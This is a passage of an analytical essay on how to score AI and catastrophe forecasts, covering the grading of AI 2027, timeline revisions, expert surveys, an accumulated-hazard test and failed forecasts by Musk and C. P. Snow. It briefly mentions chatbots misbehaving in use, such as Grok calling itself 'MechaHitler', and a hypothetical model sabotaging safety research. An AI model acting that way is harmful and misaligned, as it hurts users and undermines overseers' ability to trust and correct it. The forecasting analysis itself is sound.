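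Forecasters can make many predictions about the path to the event, including scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), companies' revenue, how much AI speeds up research, and incidents in which AI misbehaves. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had made some alongside its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, because outsiders could have checked them before the deadline.

### Which milestones are worth scoring

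A milestone helps only if the rival views of the final event imply different probabilities for that milestone. If S and L both give it 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens. *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, contains some predictions like this. One is that the leading company writes down how its models should behave, which companies were already doing when the scenario came out.

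The disagreement also has to follow from the forecasters' views of the event. S might beat L at predicting revenue just because she reads the business news. We can make the connection explicit by asking people beforehand what they would conclude from each result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey (METR 2025), which asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what several hypothetical results would imply about the speed of AI progress and its effects on society.

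Good milestones may be scarce. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of the people behind *AI 2027* expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while their co-authors Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change like that from earlier technologies. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that explosive and more cautious views like these lead to the same predictions until a strong form of AGI arrives. Eli Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though interpreting it would require care, and the newsletter changed its claim to say that the predictions do not differ "much".

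If that is roughly right, most benchmark results can't settle the dispute. The most useful evidence would be how much AI is speeding up AI research, because the two views' predictions should differ there first. But that speedup is one of the hardest things to measure.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantity, they estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

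| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was far off. The best score was 72% when the forecasters made the prediction, and they expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.5. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the forecasters doubted that any company had done a much larger training run since February 2025. They judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were also on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive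 but unreliable.

Their headline figure was that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got it by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Scored individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they cared more about what AI could do with it. This choice is sensible, because if those seven averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

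The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that even the 65% was too generous, because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres. On the measure the newsletter considered most important, how much AI speeds up software research, the group itself estimated progress at 17% of the predicted pace.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this figure was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had predicted that the speed-up would rise from 1.3 times to 1.6 times, and now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. It has gained only 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 when measured from the original starting point, a pace of 17%, but the full 0.3 when measured from the corrected one. The forecast was wrong about how useful AI already was in early 2025, but roughly right about how fast that was changing. A scorer should count the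 error in the starting point, but shouldn't treat it as a sixfold slowdown.

### Turning a pace into a date

A multiplier gives a new date for any event in the scenario:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 (2025.25), the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, the takeoff would begin at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65, which is late 2027, and end in mid-2029. These dates depend heavily on which average is used for the pace.

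| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They treated this as one piece of evidence among several. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

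The result also depends on which version of the prediction we grade. METR defines an AI system's 80% time horizon as the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Measured against that graph, the 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Measured against a typical path from the group's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's timing, it was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace. Such a path reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. At 0.66 times the predicted pace, that date would move to March 2028, and at 1.04 times, to February 2027.

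Of the two numbers the group published, 0.66 is the fairer one for judging the forecasters, because readers saw that graph. The 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind it.

A deeper problem with stretching a scenario is that its early and late parts may describe different kinds of progress. One reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* has fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, then an enormous leap. Being on time in the first part doesn't show that the leap will happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo partly accepted this in February, when they guessed that it would be hard to be confident either way about a 2027 takeoff even by the end of 2026.

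### Who does the grading

People who grade their own forecasts choose which predictions to include, how to weight them and how to interpret vague wording. The February review grades its own descriptive predictions with verdicts such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate", and a stricter grader might disagree. A reader gave one of these predictions a B or B− because nobody had said how often "frequently updated" meant.

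An outsider might not have been harsher overall, though. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found reality only about a month behind the scenario, with everything timed for August essentially achieved by the end of September. Taking five months to cover four months of the scenario is a pace of about 0.8, which is better than the group later gave itself.

In August 2026 the group regraded the scenario and found that reality was moving at 70–90% of its pace (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had also removed the old predictions from the list, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, and those about late-2025 computing, which had gone well. We therefore can't attribute the whole rise from 65% to faster progress. The biggest new miss was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which hadn't moved.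 China also had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

A multiplier also compares the scenario only with reality, so judging whether *AI 2027* did well or badly requires a rival forecast. Suppose a sceptic had expected half of *AI 2027*'s pace. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, it was 1.3 times as fast as the sceptic expected, while the scenario was 1.5 times as fast as reality, so the sceptic was closer. At 80%, the middle of the August range, the scenario was closer.

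A scorecard for another well-known forecast has this weakness in a stronger form. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard posted at the two-year mark gave these verdicts on its eight main predictions:

- Three were on track: AI that outperforms college graduates, steady growth in computing power and algorithms, and a huge rise in investment.
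- One was wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fade, but the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind.
- Two were open: AGI by 2027, and a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- It was too early to grade the last two, about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

The scorecard follows good practice by listing in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. But it gives no probabilities for its verdicts, and many people who thought AGI was decades away would also have predicted steady growth in computing power. The three successes are therefore only slight evidence for AGI by 2027.

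### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's median forecasts moved later during 2025, largely because the group corrected its forecasting model. They moved earlier again in 2026. The dates below are for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
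|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was based partly on measurements. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons had kept growing at their recent fast pace with new models, so the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple trend with a four-month doubling time, cutting the required time horizon to a third brings the forecast forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so perhaps a third of his move came from a judgement that nobody else can check.

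In August the group added two new methods, which extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding and how much money AI companies make. The simplest version of the coding method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 times, the level for an automated coder at 20 times, and the time it takes for the speed-up minus one to double at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The present speed-up is very uncertain. METR had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, though it thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would give May 2029, and starting from 4 would give September 2027.

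All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. That seems a little generous, since the same people chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously biased its choices, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple coding model before settling on his inputs.

The August forecasts also have a new condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and isn't slowed by, for example, a government. The group had been unclear about this before, and some members had already been assuming it. The condition is reasonable, but it removes one way for a forecast to fail, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

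### The November surprise

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

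If both figures are right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

In the update, the group admits an error unusually clearly. In August, the most aggressive of its model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. The group had underestimated the speed-up, and the forecast's log score was −3.2 or worse on the question where rival views of AI's future differ most. The group looked for the flaw in its model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

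There is also reason to doubt the measurement, since a forecaster thought the result so unlikely. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and METR's public report omits the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, it got values from 1.1 to 2.9. With 1.1 and the same 80%, AI's contribution would be only 1.08 times. The group also tried several ways of using recent data to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. "Probably 2027" is a fair summary of those dates, but much of the forecast depends on one study of one company.

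### Telling an update from an evasion

A forecaster who changes a date may be learning from evidence or escaping from an old claim. The clearest sign of learning is that the forecaster said in advance which evidence would matter. In February the AI Futures Project listed what it would watch and what *AI 2027* implied for the end of 2026, including:

- a research speed-up of 1.9 times
- annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company
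- an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks

The November change is based on something close to the first of these, and a low estimate from METR would presumably have moved the dates the other way.

This group has moved its dates both earlier and later, which is some evidence that it isn't just avoiding failed deadlines, since that would only require moving them later. The new dates may still be inaccurate, because a forecaster who overreacts to every piece of news would also move dates both ways. A chained score addresses both deadline avoidance and overreaction, because the forecaster keeps the penalty for each abandoned forecast.

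It also helps when forecasters say how wrong they were. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects its author's earlier expectation that AI could handle easy-to-check software tasks about 4 times as long as METR's tests suggested. It puts the figure at about 20 times and refers readers to the old post containing the error.

By these standards, most of the group's changes look like honest updates. The lowered bar in April and the new condition in August deserve more suspicion, even though the group disclosed both. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by 2028, the condition could become an excuse, and people will argue about whether companies slowed down deliberately. The group should therefore define a "substantial deliberate slowdown" now.

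### How the slower forecasts did

Forecasters who expected slower progress should face the same tests. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI experts about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones about six years later. By his count, the experts had expected AI to reach about nine of them by then, and it had reached ten.

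Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner, so they got the overall speed about right. They did less well at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone a 28% chance, the share that were reached (9 of 32), would have scored 0.22, almost as good as their separate answers. Levermore's method rounds many of their probabilities down, so it may understate their skill.

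Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 experts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted nine milestones that came earlier than this new group expected and none that came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. ChatGPT achieved five others three months after it ended, though the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

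Alexander's explanation is that people give whatever delay sounds reasonable, regardless of the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. If experts always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, the group asked six years before it happens will look very accurate. The good score in 2016 may therefore be due in large part to luck.

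The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, compared experts with superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
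| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a ratio of about 65. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the typical ratio for one question, the ratio falls to about 2.8. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and a record of many milestones nearly always needs a similar discount for correlated results.

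Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups expected too much progress in green technology. Taken individually, neither group's forecasters beat a simple rule that continued existing trends, so a forecaster who predicts AI milestones well should also have to beat that rule.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, a panel run by the same institute predicted what the 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Measured in doublings, nearly nine-tenths of the growth that experts expected over eight months had occurred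 in under three weeks. The 3.1-hour result came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already out when the survey opened, so part of the error was in underestimating an existing model.

Todd gives other examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median prediction among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

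The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI in these forecasts, AI must beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The forecasts could still be right, but if people defend a date of 2050 by pointing to slow progress on benchmarks, their record on benchmarks now counts against them. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose over nine months by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale.

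### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone could accept all these results and still reject forecasts of disaster. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe by that date. Suppose two forecasters make the same predictions about benchmarks, and both give powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. One thinks that if it does, it has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, and the other thinks 1%. Their forecasts of catastrophe by 2035 are 20% and 0.8%, but their benchmark predictions will get identical scores.

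The tournament supports this objection, since participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. But those 38 questions also covered subjects like hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so the result doesn't show that the AI questions alone would be uninformative. The 2016 survey gives another reason for caution. The experts were accurate about milestones a few years away, but their median date for human-level AI was 2061 or 2138, depending on how Grace worded the question.

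Still, the timing half of the forecast can be tested despite the objection, and some people are unworried mainly because they think powerful AI is far off. Suppose a sceptic gives powerful AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. He then puts the overall risk at 1%. If AI's progress convinces him to raise the 4% to 60%, his estimate of the overall risk rises to 15%, even if he thinks such AI is no more dangerous than before. That progress gives no reason for more worry to a sceptic who relies on AI being easy to control.

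Testing the other half requires predictions about how AI behaves and whether people can control it. *AI 2027* predicted, for example, that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. Grok's behaviour was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether their prediction had failed.

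Better predictions of this kind would need clearer criteria and a probability from each side. For example, the two forecasters who give 25% and 1% could each say how likely an AI company is to catch one of its models sabotaging safety research by the end of 2028. They would also have to say how much a yes or a no would change their original forecasts. If they gave the same probability for the sabotage, they would need another question.

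## When repeated "soon" calls count against a forecaster

Few people who dismiss a forecaster have worked out a log score. Most of them reason like this:

1. The forecaster said the event was likely by a certain date.
2. The date passed without the event.
3. A reliable forecaster would seldom be in that position.
4. So this forecaster is probably less reliable than we thought.

This is good reasoning when the premises are true, but people often use it when one of them is false.

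The first premise is false for most of the recent catastrophe forecasts. Hubinger's 10% over a decade and Christiano's rough 10% over a year both imply that the event probably won't happen in that time. The second premise holds only if people can recognise the event and any conditions the forecaster attached were met. The third depends on the stated probability, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one in ten of her 90% calls but two in five of her 60% calls.

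We also need to know how often an unreliable forecaster would have the same record. Suppose half of the people who say "90%" are calibrated and the other half are right only 30% of the time. Calibrated forecasters miss 10% of the time and unreliable ones 70%, so a single miss lowers our confidence that someone is calibrated from 50% to about 13%. If they had all said "60%" and the unreliable half were still right 30% of the time, a miss would lower it only to about 36%.

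Even when the argument works, it only justifies giving the forecaster's dates less weight. Someone who learns that a weather forecaster guesses at random should ignore the forecast of rain, but has no new reason to expect a dry day. Similarly, if an unreliable forecaster says AGI is two years away, we should believe what we would have believed without hearing it.

### A test on accumulated hazard

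To find out how surprising a forecaster's position is, we can use their own probabilities. For each period, take the probability they gave to the event not happening, and multiply these together. The product is the chance, on the forecaster's own view, of so long a silence. Its logarithm with the sign reversed is the accumulated hazard:

accumulated hazard = −ln[(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)]

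An accumulated hazard of 3 corresponds to a 5% chance that the event would not have happened, a common threshold for deciding that bad luck is a poor explanation. Here are some examples in which the event never happened.

| Forecasts | Chance of the silence on the forecaster's view | Accumulated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for a single year | 80% | 0.22 |
| Five separate two-year calls at 10% | 59% | 0.53 |
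| Five separate two-year calls at 50% | 3% | 3.5 |
| Five separate two-year calls at 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |

The forecasters in the last three rows all warned five times in ten years, but those warnings don't count equally against them, although an onlooker might say that each cried wolf five times. The forecaster who said 10% thought a decade without the event was more likely than not, while the one who said 90% has no plausible excuse.

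A year without the predicted event is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 20% chance of happening that year. If we began equally inclined to believe that forecast and a sceptic's 1%, our confidence in the 20% would fall only from 50% to 45%.

The time it takes to fail the test depends heavily on the hazard.

| Chance given to each year | Quiet years needed to fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
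| 3% | 99 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

Passing is therefore not evidence that a forecaster who gives low probabilities is accurate. A forecaster who says 3% a year will pass for the rest of her life, even if the event is impossible.

A critic can apply the test every year without making it unfair. A forecaster whose probabilities are correct can reach 3 only if the event does not happen in any period up to that point, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however often the critic checks. Many other statistical tests become less reliable with repeated checking, because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a fault. But if a critic tests 100 good forecasters of 100 unrelated events, up to five or so may eventually fail through bad luck.

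Failing the test shows that the forecaster thought it improbable that the event would not happen, but we still need a rival who gave that outcome a higher probability. As before, the periods must not overlap, and each should use the forecast in force when it began.

### Four patterns that sound alike

Four hypothetical forecasters have been talking about the imminent arrival of AGI for ten years, and it has not arrived.

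| Pattern | What the forecaster says | Accumulated hazard | Chance of the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady low hazard | "5% this year", every January | 0.51 | 60% |
| Revision with stated reasons | "50% within five years", then, after disappointing results, "20% within five years" | 0.92 | 40% |
| Confident deadline that slides | "80% within two years", five times | 8.0 | 1 in 3,125 |
| Claim that nobody can score | "It is close" | None | None |

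The third forecaster gives every two-year period an 80% chance, and when one passes without the event, she is just as sure about the next. Her fault is combining a sliding date with high confidence. A sliding date alone isn't a fault, since a constant hazard also produces one.

When a forecaster publishes her reasons, as the *AI 2027* group does, other people can check whether she learned anything. The reasons don't cancel the earlier loss, so the second forecaster in the table keeps the 0.69 from her first five years.

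The mathematician I. J. Good is a real case that is hard to classify, because his score depends on what he meant by "± 10" in one of his forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that in 1962 Good guessed 1978 as the date of an intelligence explosion. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in "c. 1994 ± 10". He had moved his date back sixteen years before the first one had passed. If we treat both dates as medians with constant hazards, his accumulated hazard at the end of 1994 was 1.04. That means there was a 35% chance of seeing no such event by then even if his forecasts were right, so the misses are only weak evidence against him. But if "± 10" meant a 95% range, he left only 2.5% for dates after 2004, and by the end of that year this forecast alone had an accumulated hazard of 3.7.

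In the fourth pattern, forecasters can decide afterwards what they meant. In the late 1950s the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that deterring general war over the next decade would be "hard at best". At the end of the Cold War he said that the likelihood of such a war had been "never very large". Both statements could be honest, since something can be difficult and still likely to succeed, but no reader in the 1950s could have inferred the second from the first. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also made an unscorable forecast, but a more candid one. In 1977 he said that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

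### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk has predicted at least three times that AI will soon outdo people:

- In 2020 he said that "vastly smarter" AI would arrive within five years, according to Keenable.
- In April 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reports in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.
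- In January 2026 he said that "we might have" AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, and that it would come no later than 2027. The quotations are in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*.

None of these reports gives a probability, so we must assume one. Let *p* be the chance he gave to each of the first two deadlines, with a constant hazard rate until each deadline. Suppose the 2020 forecast dates from the middle of that year and stood until April 2024, which is three-quarters of its five years. The 2024 forecast then ran in full to the end of 2025. His accumulated hazard at that point is 1.75 × −ln(1 − *p*).

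| Assumed meaning of his forecasts | Accumulated hazard at the end of 2025 | Chance of the silence on his view |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 6% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2% |

"Probably" suggests 60–80%, so Musk had not quite failed by the end of 2025. If his latest forecast also meant 70%, this time by the end of 2027, he will fail around the middle of 2027 unless the AI he described has arrived by then.

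Today in the Markets' *Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) says Musk's April 2024 forecast gave an earlier date than his previous ones, so at some point between 2020 and 2024 he probably gave a lower hazard than the table assumes. The same report makes the forecast conditional on having enough electricity and hardware, which can excuse almost any delay unless somebody defines "enough" beforehand. The deadline is also uncertain. According to Tangermann, in *Smarter Than Elon*, Musk said in the same interview that AGI was "probably next year, within two years", which could mean April 2026.

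The predicted event is even vaguer, because Musk gave no test for whether AI has become smarter than any human. He could cite the famous mathematics problem that AI solved in September 2026 as proof, and a critic could reply that being smarter means more than doing mathematics.

His dates do follow the third pattern. In the 21 months between the last two forecasts, his deadline for AI smarter than any human became one to two years later. His date for AI smarter than all humans combined moved from about 2029 to 2030 or 2031. Neither report mentions a reason for the change.

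Keenable's other four entries for him are about self-driving cars, including predictions of a coast-to-coast drive without a human driver by 2017 and a million robotaxis by 2020. They are some evidence about how he sets deadlines, but the list contains only misses, and he was promoting his own company's products. Overall, his dates deserve very little weight. This doesn't count against other people who give similar dates for better reasons.

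### C. P. Snow's certainty

Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) collects failed predictions about nuclear weapons. Mueller recalls that in 1960 "a distinguished pundit" called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The pundit was C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist, in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Snow's *The Physicists* (1980) includes the whole speech.

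Snow meant explosions through accident, folly or madness, and there were none in the 1960s. His prediction came true only if read literally, because governments set off hundreds of nuclear weapons in tests during that decade.

Snow's "certainty" literally means 100%, which makes the accumulated hazard infinite after one failure. If we generously read it as 99%, the accumulated hazard is 4.6, and Snow still fails the test with a single forecast. Anyone who gives more than 95% to one deadline risks failing the same way. A rival who gave such explosions a 10% chance during the decade would beat Snow by a ratio of 90, because the rival gave a 90% chance to there being no explosion and Snow gave 1%.

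It seems fairer to count Snow's forecast as a miss, although he has a partial defence because his certainty was conditional. He said that restricting nuclear arms carried some risk, but that bombs would certainly go off if the arms race continued. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except underground ones, and Snow had named a test ban as the first step, so a defender could say that the condition failed and the forecast is void. However, the arms race continued and China built a bomb, much as he had feared.

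Snow's mistake was visible at the time. He argued that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would blow up as a matter of statistics. That supports near-certainty in the long run, but not within ten years. If the chance of an explosion were 3% a year, one would be 95% likely within a century but only 26% likely within a decade. The strategist Herman Kahn (1962, *In Defense of Thinking*) seems to have had Snow's speech in mind when he complained about people who present the choice as one "between a risk and the certainty of disaster". He held that no responsible person could pose the problem so simply.

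Still, one terrible forecast doesn't make someone a habitual alarmist. The introduction to *The Physicists* mentions a May 1939 editorial in which Snow tried to calm the many people who expected bombing with ordinary explosives to be far more destructive than it turned out to be.

Other nuclear forecasts of the period score better or worse than their tone suggests. The physicist Leo Szilard, writing about all-out war, said that "our chances of getting through the next ten years without war are slim" (Szilard, 1962). If "slim" meant 10%, his accumulated hazard had reached 2.3 by 1972, which is bad but not quite a failure.

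A calmer forecast from 1974 did much worse. Mueller quotes a scientist who expected a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" about once every four or five years. This is a rate, so we can score it without guessing a probability. One explosion every four and a half years gives an accumulated hazard of 3 after thirteen and a half years, in about 1988. By 2026 the hazard had reached 11.6, about the same as for five missed calls made at 90% confidence. The scientist deserves credit for making a claim that is so easy to test.

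According to UnHerd (2021), Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that, unless something "unforeseeable" happened, one of three things would come about by the end of the century: human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. If a prediction with such an exception fails, its author can call whatever prevented it unforeseeable.

### Other people's failed AI forecasts

Many critics go further and count earlier forecasters' failures against today's forecasters. In *Will AI Destroy the World?* (Miron), for example, the economist Jeffrey Miron recalls the 1960s panic about automation, when people predicted mass unemployment that never came. He grants that this time may be different, but writes that "we would bet against it".

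The most cited evidence about AI forecasts comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, made in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they had placed human-level AI about as far ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts and that current forecasts looked just like failed ones.

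Katja Grace later found that the first conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed, as she reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016). According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the mistake came to light because the authors' public data didn't separate experts from non-experts. In a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

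The cluster remains after the correction, since 34 of the 95 predictions fall between 16 and 25 years ahead regardless of who counts as an expert. Some people explain it cynically, saying that a forecaster who predicts AI in twenty years sounds relevant but will probably have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala considered the numbers only weak evidence of such a preference. They also tested another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The data gave this theory little support, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

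The cluster counts against forecasters less than it seems to. Someone who has said "my median is twenty years away" every year since 1956 has implied a hazard of about 3.4% a year, which adds up to 2.4 over 70 years. The chance of the event not happening in that time is 9%, so even this forecaster passes the test and will until about 2042.

The resemblance between current forecasts and failed ones is also weak evidence against the current ones. As with the milestone surveys, people who always say "twenty years" will eventually be right, and their forecast will look the same as the ones that failed. The fifteen failures aren't independent trials, because they all concern the same event. Armstrong also reduced each forecast to a single date, using the midpoint when someone gave a range, so a forecast could count as a failure before its range had ended.

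Armstrong and Sotala make a better argument when they explain why experts might do badly. People become good at predicting when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets that from forecasting the arrival of human-level AI. People also predict the results of hard work and money better than they predict new ideas. A forecast based on growth in computing power is therefore credible only if its author can show that human-level AI needs no new ideas. Many of today's forecasts rely on this kind of growth, so the challenge still applies to them.

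But they concluded that we should be much less certain about any date for AI. Suppose a forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2050. If she learns that people like her are often badly wrong, she should give more probability to both 2028 and 2080. Critics tend to take the conclusion to mean only that AI will arrive later.

### How much did early researchers exaggerate?

Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see whether AI's history of hype should make us discount current forecasts. He found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. But some of the best-known examples are weaker evidence of hype than they seem.

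A careful scorer would leave out the prediction, attributed to Marvin Minsky, of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions treats it as a plain miss, but it comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, and Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author also made serious mistakes. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the Moon by itself. Minsky may still have said something similar.

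Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates this to 1960, but the archive dates it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant human-level AI. His prediction was still far too optimistic on any natural reading.

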